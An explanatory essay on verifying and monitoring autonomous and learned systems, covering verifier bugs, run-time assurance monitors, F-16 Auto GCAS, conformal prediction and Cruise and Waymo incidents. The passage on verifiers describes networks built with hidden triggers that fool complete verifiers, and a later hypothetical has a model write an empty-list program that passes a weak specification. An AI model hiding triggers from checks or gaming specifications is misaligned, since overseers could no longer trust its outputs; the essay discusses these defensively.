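Rice's theorem, from 1953, covers any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others don't. It states that no single procedure can examine every possible program, including those that run forever, and always say correctly whether it has the property. The theorem does not apply to a ReLU network of fixed size, because checking every on/off combination of its units always gives an answer eventually, though it may take longer than anyone can wait.

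There are other ways around this limit for ordinary programs. The theorem permits a verifier to answer "don't know", and programmers can write code whose correctness is easy to prove. Mathematicians similarly prove theorems without having a general method for deciding whether a statement is a theorem. Melo and colleagues made a similar argument about AI in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They accept that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned with its makers' intentions, and propose building systems that always halt from parts already proven to be acceptable. It is unclear whether anything as capable as a modern language model could be built this way.

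An approving authority can't promise to reach a verdict on every program a supplier might submit, so it must be free to reject a program because the supplier has not made it provable.

### Bugs in software that had been proven correct

Proofs about ordinary software have a longer record than proofs about networks, and researchers have searched the proven programs for bugs. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), by Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, examined three programs that keep several computers in agreement and that their developers had proven correct. It found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong answers.

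Eleven of the bugs were in the unproven code that connects the proven part to the operating system, the disk and the network. Three were in the specifications. Two were in the verification tools, and one of these could let an incorrect program pass. The team found no bugs in the protocols by which the computers reach agreement. Those protocols are notoriously hard to get right and were the reason for attempting a proof.

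*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports more than 325 new bugs, found by giving randomly generated programs to compilers and comparing the results. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor, so a bug in it can introduce errors into a correct program. One of the compilers tested was CompCert, whose developers had proven most of its translation steps correct. Early versions had bugs in a part the proof did not cover, and one in the description of the processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number. Six years of processor time found no errors in the proven middle part, where every other compiler tested had some.

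These results support proof as a way to eliminate the errors it covers. Random tests of the proven core are therefore probably wasted, and an assessor should spend that part of the testing budget on what the proof assumes to be correct: the unproven connecting code, the description of the hardware, and the specification, where the trouble with Ariane 5 began.

Leahy and colleagues point out that even a simple rule that a self-driving car must stop for pedestrians involves perceiving a person in the sensor signals, deciding to stop and carrying out the decision. Engineers describe each of these steps in different terms. They may be able to prove something about any one step, but combining the proofs into a claim about the whole car is much harder. The space-debris gripper that ran into the limits of its hardware had been verified unusually thoroughly. According to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous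 Systems*, its engineers wrote 20 formal requirements, from avoiding collisions to applying the right force, and checked them with a combination of proofs and monitors that ran alongside the software.

### Verifiers that get the arithmetic wrong

Most proofs about neural networks treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, so a network's output when it runs can differ from its output in the proof.

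In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard exploited rounding errors to find small changes to pictures that altered a network's label, even though a verifier had certified that no small change could. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues went further and built networks with a hidden trigger that the verifier missed.

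Some verifiers allow for rounding. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) that this is not enough if the verifier guarantees only the result of exact arithmetic, because the deployed network may add its numbers in a different order or at a different precision, and so round them differently. They built networks that change their behaviour when they detect such differences, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks.

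Such a trap has to be built deliberately, so the last two results matter most when a supplier might be dishonest. The simplest protection against ordinary rounding errors is a margin between the proven bound and the required limit. The small network above stays at or below 1, and no plausible rounding error would carry it past 1.5. A proof with little margin deserves more suspicion because a small rounding error could invalidate it.

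In earlier years, the competition's organisers accepted a counterexample if it missed the stated limits by a tiny amount, so two tools could give opposite answers about the same property and both be right. In 2026, they required the counterexample's input to satisfy the limits exactly. If the network's output missed by up to 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but its answer could not overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases can still depend on which software runs the network.

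Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. In the main part of the competition, the organisers rejected at least one answer from eight of the 13 tools, because it was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One unfinished tool gave 955 of the rejected answers, which its author blames on a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The winner had one answer rejected out of more than 3,000.

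A false claim of proof is harder to catch than a bad counterexample, because the organisers can detect it only if they already know the answer or another tool finds a counterexample. On the small transformer networks, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, while the overall winner reported 123. ACT may use a better method. But 10 of its answers on other problems were rejected, and the proposers of the transformer set had removed the questions for which they could find counterexamples, which makes the set poor at exposing mistakes. The organisers eventually want every tool to output a proof that other software can check. An assessor can already ask a supplier for such a proof, or at least for the same result from two unrelated tools.

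### The dispute over proving AI safe in the open world

While a proof about a compiler requires a description of a processor, a proof that an AI system will not hurt anybody requires a description of whatever the system can affect, which may include people, weather and other software.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose that the developers of powerful AI systems provide three things: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which proves that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification. The guarantee could be an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than a proof that harm is impossible.

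Nobody can model everything, but a world model can be incomplete if it errs on the side of caution. A car's model can allow a pedestrian to move in any direction at up to, say, 3 metres per second, without predicting what she will do. A proof using that model will cover her stepping into the road within that speed limit for any reason, including reasons nobody has imagined.

A car travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) that takes half a second to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 12 metres and 1.9 seconds to stop. In that time, the pedestrian can cover nearly 6 metres. A car that had to rule out every possible collision with a pedestrian could therefore hardly drive at this speed past an occupied pavement, as human drivers routinely do. The engineers can assume that people on pavements mostly stay there, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption being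 true.

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that the programme cannot deliver what its advocates hope for. He accepts proofs about software, but says that a proof concerns symbols and applies to the physical world only through a model, which is at best a rough approximation over a short time. The dangers that worry people most, such as an AI system helping somebody to make a pathogen, involve biology that nobody can model in enough detail and starting conditions that nobody can measure. He doubts that AI will become good enough to remove these obstacles before the dangers arrive. He also points out that a user can't check a guarantee about a physical machine just by reading the proof, because someone has to keep inspecting the machine to confirm that it still matches what the proof describes.

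Researchers who build autonomous systems share some of these doubts. Leahy and colleagues write that unknown aspects of an environment are inherently impossible to model, so designers must rely on expectations. Topcu and colleagues write that formal methods have had limited impact on autonomous systems partly because nobody has written clear requirements for them.

How much a proof can establish about safety depends on the kind of harm. "The arm moves faster than 1.5 metres per second" and "the car touches a person" are physical events that a crude, cautious model can capture. Whether a molecule would be dangerous is harder to model. Engineers could prove that a DNA synthesiser makes only sequences on an approved list, which would be valuable, but biologists would still have to judge whether everything on the list is harmless. Dickson seems right about harms like the dangerous molecule, but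 too pessimistic about the physical events.

One set of questions in the competition illustrates the dispute on a small scale. One network generates a road scene with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and a second estimates the distance from the picture. Tools then try to prove that the estimate is close to the chosen distance. The first network is a world model, so a proof can cover meaningful situations instead of arbitrary changes to pixels. The best tools answered 20 of the 21 questions, proving 8 properties and disproving 12. However, the model uses only four numbers to represent everything about the surroundings except the distance. The proof doesn't cover scenes that the model can't generate, such as one with a vehicle carrying a large mirror.

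Engineers have proved some properties of larger systems. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes an underwater vehicle that follows pipes or cables through currents that are only partly known. Its developers have proved properties of the network that interprets its sonar and of parts of its control loop. They also calculate which states the vehicle could reach while it is operating, to account for uncertainty about the water. This is much closer to what Dalrymple and colleagues have in mind than a proof about a single photograph, though a pipeline on the seabed is much simpler than a city.

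Dickson's prediction that AI would not help much in time looks weaker than it did, at least for software. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Dalrymple's co-author Max Tegmark, gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs that a computer could check. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, a language designed for such proofs, and on 27% in Lean, which mathematicians use. On an older Dafny test, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, is further evidence against the prediction. Its developers had an AI model write the tool over two months. In the main part of the competition, Vibecheck answered 3,108 questions to the winner's 3,164, and none of its answers were rejected.

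None of this answers Dickson's main objection. People supplied the specification in every case, and where a proof relied on a model of the physical world, as with the road scenes, it assumed the model was accurate. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, another of Dalrymple's co-authors, and his colleagues suggest a less strict approach, in which a separate AI system estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the probability is too high. This requires no formal proof, but someone then has to establish that the estimates are good, which brings back the problems of testing.

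The specification also matters more when proofs are easy to produce. Suppose a programmer asks a model for a program that sorts a list of patients by urgency, and specifies only that each patient in the output must be at least as urgent as the next. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the proof takes one line. A human programmer would never write it, because she knows what the list is for. A model that searches for anything the checker will accept may well write it, and the checker will report that the program is correct.

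## Limiting harm with monitors and fallback controls

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) describes a sorting system that would have caught the empty list. It pairs a fast, complicated sorting program that nobody has verified with a slow, simple one that engineers have proven correct. The fast program may rearrange the items but cannot add, change or delete any. When it finishes, a verified routine checks that the items are in order. If they aren't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is therefore correct whatever is wrong with the fast program.

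The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha set out in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), adds a run-time monitor that watches the system in operation and intervenes when the system is about to cross a limit. Engineers rely on this monitor instead of trying to predict what the complicated part will do. The general name for this approach is run-time assurance.

### Acting while recovery is still possible

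Checking a steering or braking command is harder than checking a sorted list, because often nobody knows which command is correct. Sha's rule is to accept a command if the simple controller could still recover from the state it leads to, and to reject it otherwise.

Take a car driving towards a wall. An unverified program controls its speed, and the simple controller can only brake, at 7 metres per second squared. Ten times a second, the monitor goes through these steps:

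1. It reads the car's position and speed and the command that the program proposes.
2. It calculates the position and speed that the car would have a tenth of a second later.
3. It works out whether the car could still stop in time from there.
4. If so, it passes the command on. If not, it brakes.

At 15 metres per second, the car needs 16.1 metres to stop. If the program proposes to hold this speed 18.5 metres from the wall, the monitor allows the command because the car will still be 17 metres away at the next check. At 17 metres, the same command would leave only 15.5 metres, so the monitor brakes at once and the car stops about a metre from the wall.

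A monitor that waited for an obvious emergency would act too late. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car heading for a wall at 100 mph from two feet away, which hasn't hit the wall yet even though no controller can prevent the crash.

The car starts in a state from which it can stop, and every command that the monitor accepts leads to another such state. If the monitor rejects a command, braking keeps the car safe. So the car never hits the wall, whether the commands come from a neural network, a person or a random-number generator. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers don't have to repeat this argument when they change the main controller. That is a great advantage when that controller is a learned component that developers retrain every month.

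The argument depends on how well the car can brake. On ice, where it can decelerate at only 3 metres per second squared, the car needs 37.5 metres to stop, and the monitor will not prevent it from hitting the wall. The engineers still have to get a few physical quantities right, though this is much easier than foreseeing everything a neural network might do.

Engineers also have to protect the simple controller. Sha requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt it, that it always runs on time, and that it works despite every fault the engineers have allowed for. He cites the Boeing 777, which pairs a complex flight controller with a simpler one based on control laws that the Boeing 747 had used for over 25 years.

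### Pulling an F-16 away from the ground

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies the same rule to a human pilot. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground. Pilots can faint in tight turns, become disoriented or concentrate too hard on a target.

Auto GCAS repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at 5g, five times the force of gravity. It compares this path with a digital terrain map plus a safety margin. When the path is about to touch the margin, the system takes over and flies the manoeuvre, then returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

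In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona fainted in a turn at nearly 9g. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Preventing collisions came third in the designers' order of requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The system must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, for example, and the pilot can interrupt it or turn it off. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. One pilot thought that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off. Researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, to find out how late the system should act.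 The designers concluded that pilots would not object to a recovery that began within the last 1.5 seconds before it was too late to avoid a collision.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The company gave these figures as minimums when it announced a contract to equip Israeli aircraft, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. For comparison, DefenceTalk quotes a member of an Air Force test squadron who counted 34 F-16 crashes of the kind the system is meant to prevent, and 24 deaths, between 1992 and 2004.

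Counting saves requires a judgement about what would have happened without the system. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that for another fighter, the F-22, the Air Force Safety Center counts three saves and Lockheed Martin only one. A pilot may also wake up in time to avoid a crash. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) describes a Taiwanese pilot who fainted in December 2025 in an F-16 without Auto GCAS, fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000, and came round after repeated calls from his wingman. Still, a dozen cases is a strong record for a system that acts only in the last moments. An assessor would also want to know how many crashes it failed to prevent and how often it acted unnecessarily.

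The standards organisation ASTM has a standard for such designs on unmanned aircraft, F3269. Hobbs and colleagues call it the first ASTM standard for run-time assurance for them. The original version followed Simplex, and a later one also allows monitors that adjust a command gradually instead of switching controllers. The standard covers aircraft with several fallback manoeuvres, which can conflict. An aircraft may have to climb to miss a hill and turn to stay out of forbidden airspace. If it deals with the hill first, it may enter the airspace, even though each monitor works correctly on its own.

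### When two small numbers can be multiplied

Suppose a controller fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours, and its monitor misses one failure in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives one unprotected failure in a million hours. This calculation is tempting because testers could not easily demonstrate such a low rate for the controller alone.

As with the two brake computers, it is correct only if the controller and the monitor fail independently. If even 2% of the controller's failures have a cause that also disables the monitor, such as a dirty shared sensor, the pair fails about once in 48,000 hours.

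Engineers once hoped to avoid shared causes of failure by having separate teams write programs for the same task. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this with 27 versions of a program that decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Students at two universities wrote them from the same specification. On a million test inputs, the average version failed 0.07% of the time. At least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if the failures were independent. Programmers working separately had made mistakes on the same difficult cases. Butler and Finelli (1991) note in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that later experiments confirmed the result.

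They also explain why testing can't justify the assumption that programs fail independently. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they fail together once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing has only about an 8% chance of revealing a joint failure. The testers would probably conclude that the programs were independent and overstate the pair's reliability a thousandfold.

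Separate programs are still worth having. Burns and Littlewood point out in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* that majority voting among three versions brought considerable benefits on average in Knight and Leveson's own data. But it is hard to work out how reliable a particular combination is.

### A monitor simple enough to be perfect

Bev Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby found a case where the multiplication is valid. They asked assessors to estimate the probability that the monitor is imperfect, meaning that it would fail at some point, instead of how often it fails.

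If the monitor is perfect, the pair never fails. If it is imperfect, assessors can assume the worst case, in which it misses every failure of the main controller. The pair can then fail only when the controller fails *and* the monitor is imperfect. Whether the monitor is imperfect is fixed and does not vary with the difficulty of the input, so assessors can multiply the two probabilities. If the controller fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the monitor is imperfect, the chance that the pair fails on a given demand is at most one in a million.

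Every copy of the monitor has the same design, so either the whole fleet has no such failures or it may have one in every 1,000 demands. The assessors are 99.9% sure that the fleet has none.

They can be this sure only of a monitor short enough to prove correct and test thoroughly. Burns and Littlewood add that errors in the two estimates may be linked, because assessors who misunderstand the application may be too optimistic about both parts. The specification that both parts share can also be wrong. For example, both may meet its deadline for every calculation even though that deadline is too long for stable flight.

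Simple monitors also tend to be crude. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes one for driverless cars that detects obstacles with a laser scanner and a conventional algorithm. Engineers can calculate which obstacles it is certain to detect (the further away an object is, the taller it must be) and derive a safe maximum speed from this. But the monitor cannot identify objects and can only order a full stop, so it can make the car considerably less useful even when the learned software is working perfectly.

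Their improved version first reports to the learned software which limit it was about to break and lets it propose another action. It also lets the monitor use lane markings detected by the learned software, although safety standards normally forbid this. Bansal and colleagues derive conditions under which this preserves the guarantee, including that lane detection must not depend on obstacle detection. In their example, however, both functions use the same sensor inputs, so a sensor fault could still cause errors in both.

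### Monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can check the distance to a wall, but nobody can write a similar rule to check whether a network will misread a picture. Engineers can instead try to detect distribution shift, a difference between the situations used for training and those the system encounters in use. An out-of-distribution detector scores how unusual each input looks and hands control to the fallback if the score is too high.

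No detector works for every kind of unfamiliar input, because every detector accepts some inputs and the next unfamiliar one may be among them. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath proved in 2021 that no method can be guaranteed to beat chance without an assumption about which unfamiliar inputs will occur. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang et al., 2022) proves that when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, learning a reliable detector can be impossible however much data is available, and it also gives conditions under which learning one is possible. Like the theorems about proof, these results concern the general problem. Engineers can still build a good detector for a condition they foresee, such as fog.

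Detectors do well when unfamiliar inputs are very different from familiar ones. OpenOOD, a widely used set of tests, measures how often a detector gives an unfamiliar picture a higher unfamiliarity rating than a familiar one, so guessing would score 50%. In results from 2023 and 2024 on a large photograph collection, the best methods scored about 95% when the unfamiliar pictures were obviously different. When the unfamiliar pictures showed new objects that resembled the familiar ones, the best score was about 80%, slightly better than the 76% from using the network's own confidence.

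Li and colleagues argued in 2025 that most such detectors do not measure whether an input is unfamiliar, because they rely on a network trained only to tell familiar categories apart. A network trained to separate cats from dogs, for example, may confidently label an aeroplane as a cat if the picture contains a feature that the network uses to tell the two animals apart. In 2026, Bansal and colleagues judged that a network's estimates of its own uncertainty can flag doubtful outputs but give no firm guarantee of safety.

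False alarms are a further problem. A detector might catch 95% of unfamiliar pictures and wrongly flag 5% of familiar ones, in a car where one picture in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Of every 100,000 pictures, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995. At ten pictures a second, the car would get a false alarm about every two seconds. Engineers can make the car wait for several alarms in a row before it responds, but then it reacts later. Even a perfect detector would miss failures on familiar inputs and raise the alarm for harmless novelties, such as a new advertisement on a bus.

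### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, adds a margin of error to a model's output. Its guarantee is exact and requires no knowledge of how the model works.

Engineers can calculate a margin of error for a network that estimates the distance to the car ahead. They compare 999 of its estimates with the true distances and rank the errors from smallest to largest. If the 950th error is 2.1 metres, they give every new estimate a margin of 2.1 metres either way. The next error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible places in the ranking, so there is at least a 95% chance that the true distance lies within the margin, though a less accurate network will have a wider margin.

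The guarantee assumes that the new case comes from the same conditions as the 999 old ones, or more exactly that any order of the 1,000 cases is equally likely. Statisticians call this exchangeability. A distribution shift breaks this assumption, so the guarantee no longer holds in unfamiliar surroundings, where a monitor is needed most.

The 95% is also an average. If 5% of driving takes place in fog, the margin could be wrong every time in fog and right every time in clear weather. In a week when half the driving is in fog, it would be wrong half the time.

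Engineers need at least 999,999 measured errors to promise at most one miss in a million. A 95% margin requires far fewer, but at ten estimates a second it allows a miss every two seconds on average.

Gibbs and Candès (2021) designed a version that widens the margin after each miss and narrows it after each success. This keeps the long-run rate of misses close to the target even when conditions change. However, the system has to learn the true answer soon after each estimate, and it can still miss repeatedly before the margin is wide enough. Those misses may be acceptable when forecasting electricity demand, but in a car even one could cause a crash.

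Robotics researchers use the method to decide when to raise an alarm. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector on the internal signals of models that control robot arms, and tests it on tasks that were not in its training data. It sets the alarm threshold from successful runs, so the guarantee limits how often the detector interrupts a run that would have succeeded, but not how many failures it misses, which is the figure that matters most for safety.

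### People as monitors

When engineers cannot build a good enough monitor, they often ask a person to watch the system. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that this is odd, since engineers automate a task because they think a machine will do it better than a person. She cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. The supervisor also gets out of practice, yet has to take over when the machine cannot cope, which is when the task is likely to be unusually hard.

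In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh measured how often people notice automation failures. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. Those whose system varied in reliability noticed 82% of its failures, while those whose system's reliability stayed constant noticed only 33%.

A supervisor can therefore become less effective as the machine improves. Suppose a car fails once in 100 hours and its driver catches 90% of the failures, so that one gets through every 1,000 hours. Engineers then improve the car so that it fails once in 10,000 hours, but the driver now catches only half the failures because they are so rare. One gets through every 20,000 hours. The car is 100 times as reliable as before, but the car and driver together are only 20 times as reliable. Assessors who applied the 90% measured in the old car to the new one would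 make the same mistake as with the two programs.

Even an attentive person needs time to take back control. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to do so at motorway speed, with no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and 6.1 for those who had been reading. The slowest took almost 26 seconds, in which a car at 70 mph travels about 800 metres. People react faster in urgent situations. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) reviewed 129 studies, many of them involving such situations, and found an average of about 2.7 seconds, or about 85 metres at 70 mph.

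In most of these experiments, the car signalled the driver to take over. If the software doesn't detect its own failure, the driver has to notice it first. The operator at Tempe got an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the crews of Patriot air-defence missiles have had only seconds to overrule a mistaken identification. Topcu and colleagues warn that the hand-over can itself cause failures, for example if the person assumes that the machine is in control while the machine operates as if the person were.

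People are more useful when the decision can wait. A driverless taxi that meets confusing roadworks can stop and ask a remote employee what to do. It doesn't matter much whether the answer takes three seconds or thirty, as long as the taxi has stopped somewhere safe.

### When no fallback is safe

A car that stops on a railway crossing may be in more danger than one that keeps moving. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest circling in a safe area, but only until the fuel runs low. A surgical robot that freezes halfway through closing an artery leaves the patient bleeding.

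The fallback can also injure people. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver knocked a woman into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the event as a side collision, so the car pulled over as designed and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but the software did not detect that someone was under the car.

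A vehicle can also fail to complete its journey even when each step is safe. For example, an electric ambulance could avoid every collision but take so many cautious detours that it runs out of charge before reaching the hospital. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that most driving monitors check for collisions and similar immediate dangers, and proposes also checking whether the vehicle can still complete its journey with its remaining resources.

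Finally, a monitor depends on accurate data. Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a terrain database, according to Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*, so a mast built since the last survey could be missing from its map. If the navigation unit wrongly indicated that the aircraft was upside down, the system might roll it over and pull it into the ground. The designers therefore added checks on the incoming data, and the system does not act if it detects a fault in equipment it depends on. This prevents a dangerous manoeuvre but leaves the pilot without protection while the fault lasts. After a Taiwanese F-16 crashed in January 2026, a former instructor cautioned against blaming the lack of Auto GCAS, according to NOWnews. The instructor said the system gets its data from the mission computer and could not have worked if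 that computer had failed.

The parking robot on the polished floor has the same weakness if its monitor uses the main distance sensor, because the reflection that misleads the robot will also mislead the monitor. A bumper that cuts the motor on contact would still work, since it doesn't depend on reflected light. But it acts only once the robot has touched the attendant, so the robot must also move slowly enough for the touch to be harmless.

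## Releasing a system in stages and learning from its failures

Staged release limits the harm from unforeseen failures by exposing few people to them at first. Developers begin with a few units in easy conditions and a narrow operational design domain, meaning the places, weather, speeds and tasks for which the system has approval. Before the first journey, they decide which results would justify widening the release and which would stop it. They investigate every incident and repair the system before the fleet grows.

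Real traffic reveals failures that designers missed. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI*, Cummings (2026) sorted Californian driverless-car crashes from 2023 by cause. In half of them, another vehicle ran into the back of the driverless car, possibly because the car had braked for an obstacle that wasn't there. Another 33% followed an unexpected action by somebody else. She writes that developers had anticipated only the remaining kinds, missed obstacles (10%) and planning mistakes (7%). Outsiders can't easily check what developers anticipated, and some of the rear-end crashes were probably ordinary tailgating. But even if developers had failed to anticipate only half of the crashes she says they missed, those would still be about two-fifths of the total.

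### What a pilot fleet can show

Suppose 100 driverless cars each run ten hours a day for 30 days, for a total of 30,000 hours. If they have no serious failures, the developers can use the 3/r rule to reject a rate of one serious failure in 10,000 hours with 95% confidence. If the rate really is that high, they should expect about three serious failures during the trial.

Using fewer cars does not reduce the number of failures. Ten cars would take 300 days to run the same 30,000 hours and would have the same three failures. But a small fleet gives engineers more time to react. If they need a week to find the cause of a failure and the cars keep running meanwhile, 100 cars will have another 0.7 failures on average, and 10,000 cars will have 70. Halting the whole fleet at the first serious failure limits each attempt to about one failure, but the count of hours starts again after the repair.

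Each widening brings a new risk. In the table, the fleet grows tenfold after every month without a serious failure.

| Cars | Hours in 30 days | Rate rejected by a month without failures | Failures to expect if the true rate is only just below the one rejected a month earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 hours | No earlier month |
| 1,000 | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 30 |
| 10,000 | 3 million | 1 in a million hours | 30 |

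Thirty serious failures in a month would be intolerable, so the developers need either to expand the fleet more slowly or to set a strict rule for stopping. With 1,000 cars, a system that bad would have about one serious failure a day, so a rule that halts the fleet after the first failure would stop it in about a day. They should write the rule down before release, because after a failure somebody can always argue that it was a special case.

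Developers can also count near misses and traffic violations. If a car makes 100 dangerous manoeuvres for every injury it causes, counting the manoeuvres in a pilot fleet will reveal the problem about 100 times sooner than counting injuries. A rising count of near misses is a good reason to stop, but a low count is weak evidence of safety because nobody knows this ratio for a new system.

Some failures appear only in a large fleet. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars froze and blocked traffic during a major power failure in San Francisco in December 2025 because the traffic lights had gone out. Hundreds of stationary taxis can keep ambulances from getting through, while a single one is only a nuisance.

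### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise taxi dragged a woman along a San Francisco street. Its designers had not allowed for a person under the car, and it had no sensors that could detect her there. But according to Cummings, its cameras had detected her just before its accelerometers registered an impact. A human driver who had just hit somebody and could no longer see her would be unlikely to drive on.

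This failure was obvious without a monitoring programme, but regulators were slow to learn all of it. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, did not mention that the car had dragged the pedestrian. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024, Cruise admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report, and agreed to pay $500,000. A regulator that relies on companies' own incident reports may not learn the details that would have led it to act.

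Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after such a crash. No one knows whether the repair worked on the road, because Cruise never returned to driverless passenger service and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024. Cruise estimated in the recall filing that, without the change, a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles. By the 3/r rule, its cars would have had to drive 30 million to 300 million miles without such a crash to show that the new software did better, but they had driven only about five million miles without a driver.

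### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for such a bus and then drove past it.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. The software had long included features to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. These features had not caused this behaviour until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' actions. After that, a car waiting behind or opposite a school bus could compute that it was in the bus's way and move off. Like Ariane 5's leftover alignment routine, the old features became dangerous when another part of the system changed.

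Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. The first known event was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and kept going. Waymo's own monitoring detected it. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. Waymo installed a correction in stages between 5 and 17 November, and in December it formally recalled 3,067 cars that already had the correction. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. According to NHTSA, the fleet drove about two million miles a week, which comes to roughly 18 million miles between the wide deployment and the end of the repair.

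The repair was at best partial. Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November after the updates, although some cars may not yet have received them. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped correctly for an Austin bus and asked a remote employee, "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the employee answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Stopping to ask a person is a sensible fallback, but correcting the car's priorities could not have prevented the employee's wrong answer.

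In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the defect, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said every car had the update. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. This may mean that later changes worked better than the first one, but those eight months include the summer holidays, and a citation depends on a camera recording the violation and the police acting on it.

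Waymo also points out that human drivers in Austin used to pass stopped school buses more than 10,000 times a year. But human drivers vastly outnumber Waymo's cars, so the comparison means little without knowing how often each group encountered a stopped school bus.

### Closed lanes and flooded roads

Waymo's freeway service had a similar history in 2026. On 11 April, one of its cars drove past closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix, and on 19 April five more did the same. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that a company committee began reviewing the six events on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had made operational changes. A rule to stop freeway driving after one such event would have taken the cars off freeways before 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The software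 had failed to recognise the construction zone, or had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo stopped its freeway service, updated the software and began to resume the service on 25 June.

In November, three Waymo cars entered another closed stretch of freeway near San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. The department noted that the new incidents had happened after corrective actions were taken in response to the May incidents, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the country. It also filed another recall for closed lanes, covering all 4,488 of its driverless cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo was still working on the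 remedy when it announced the recall.

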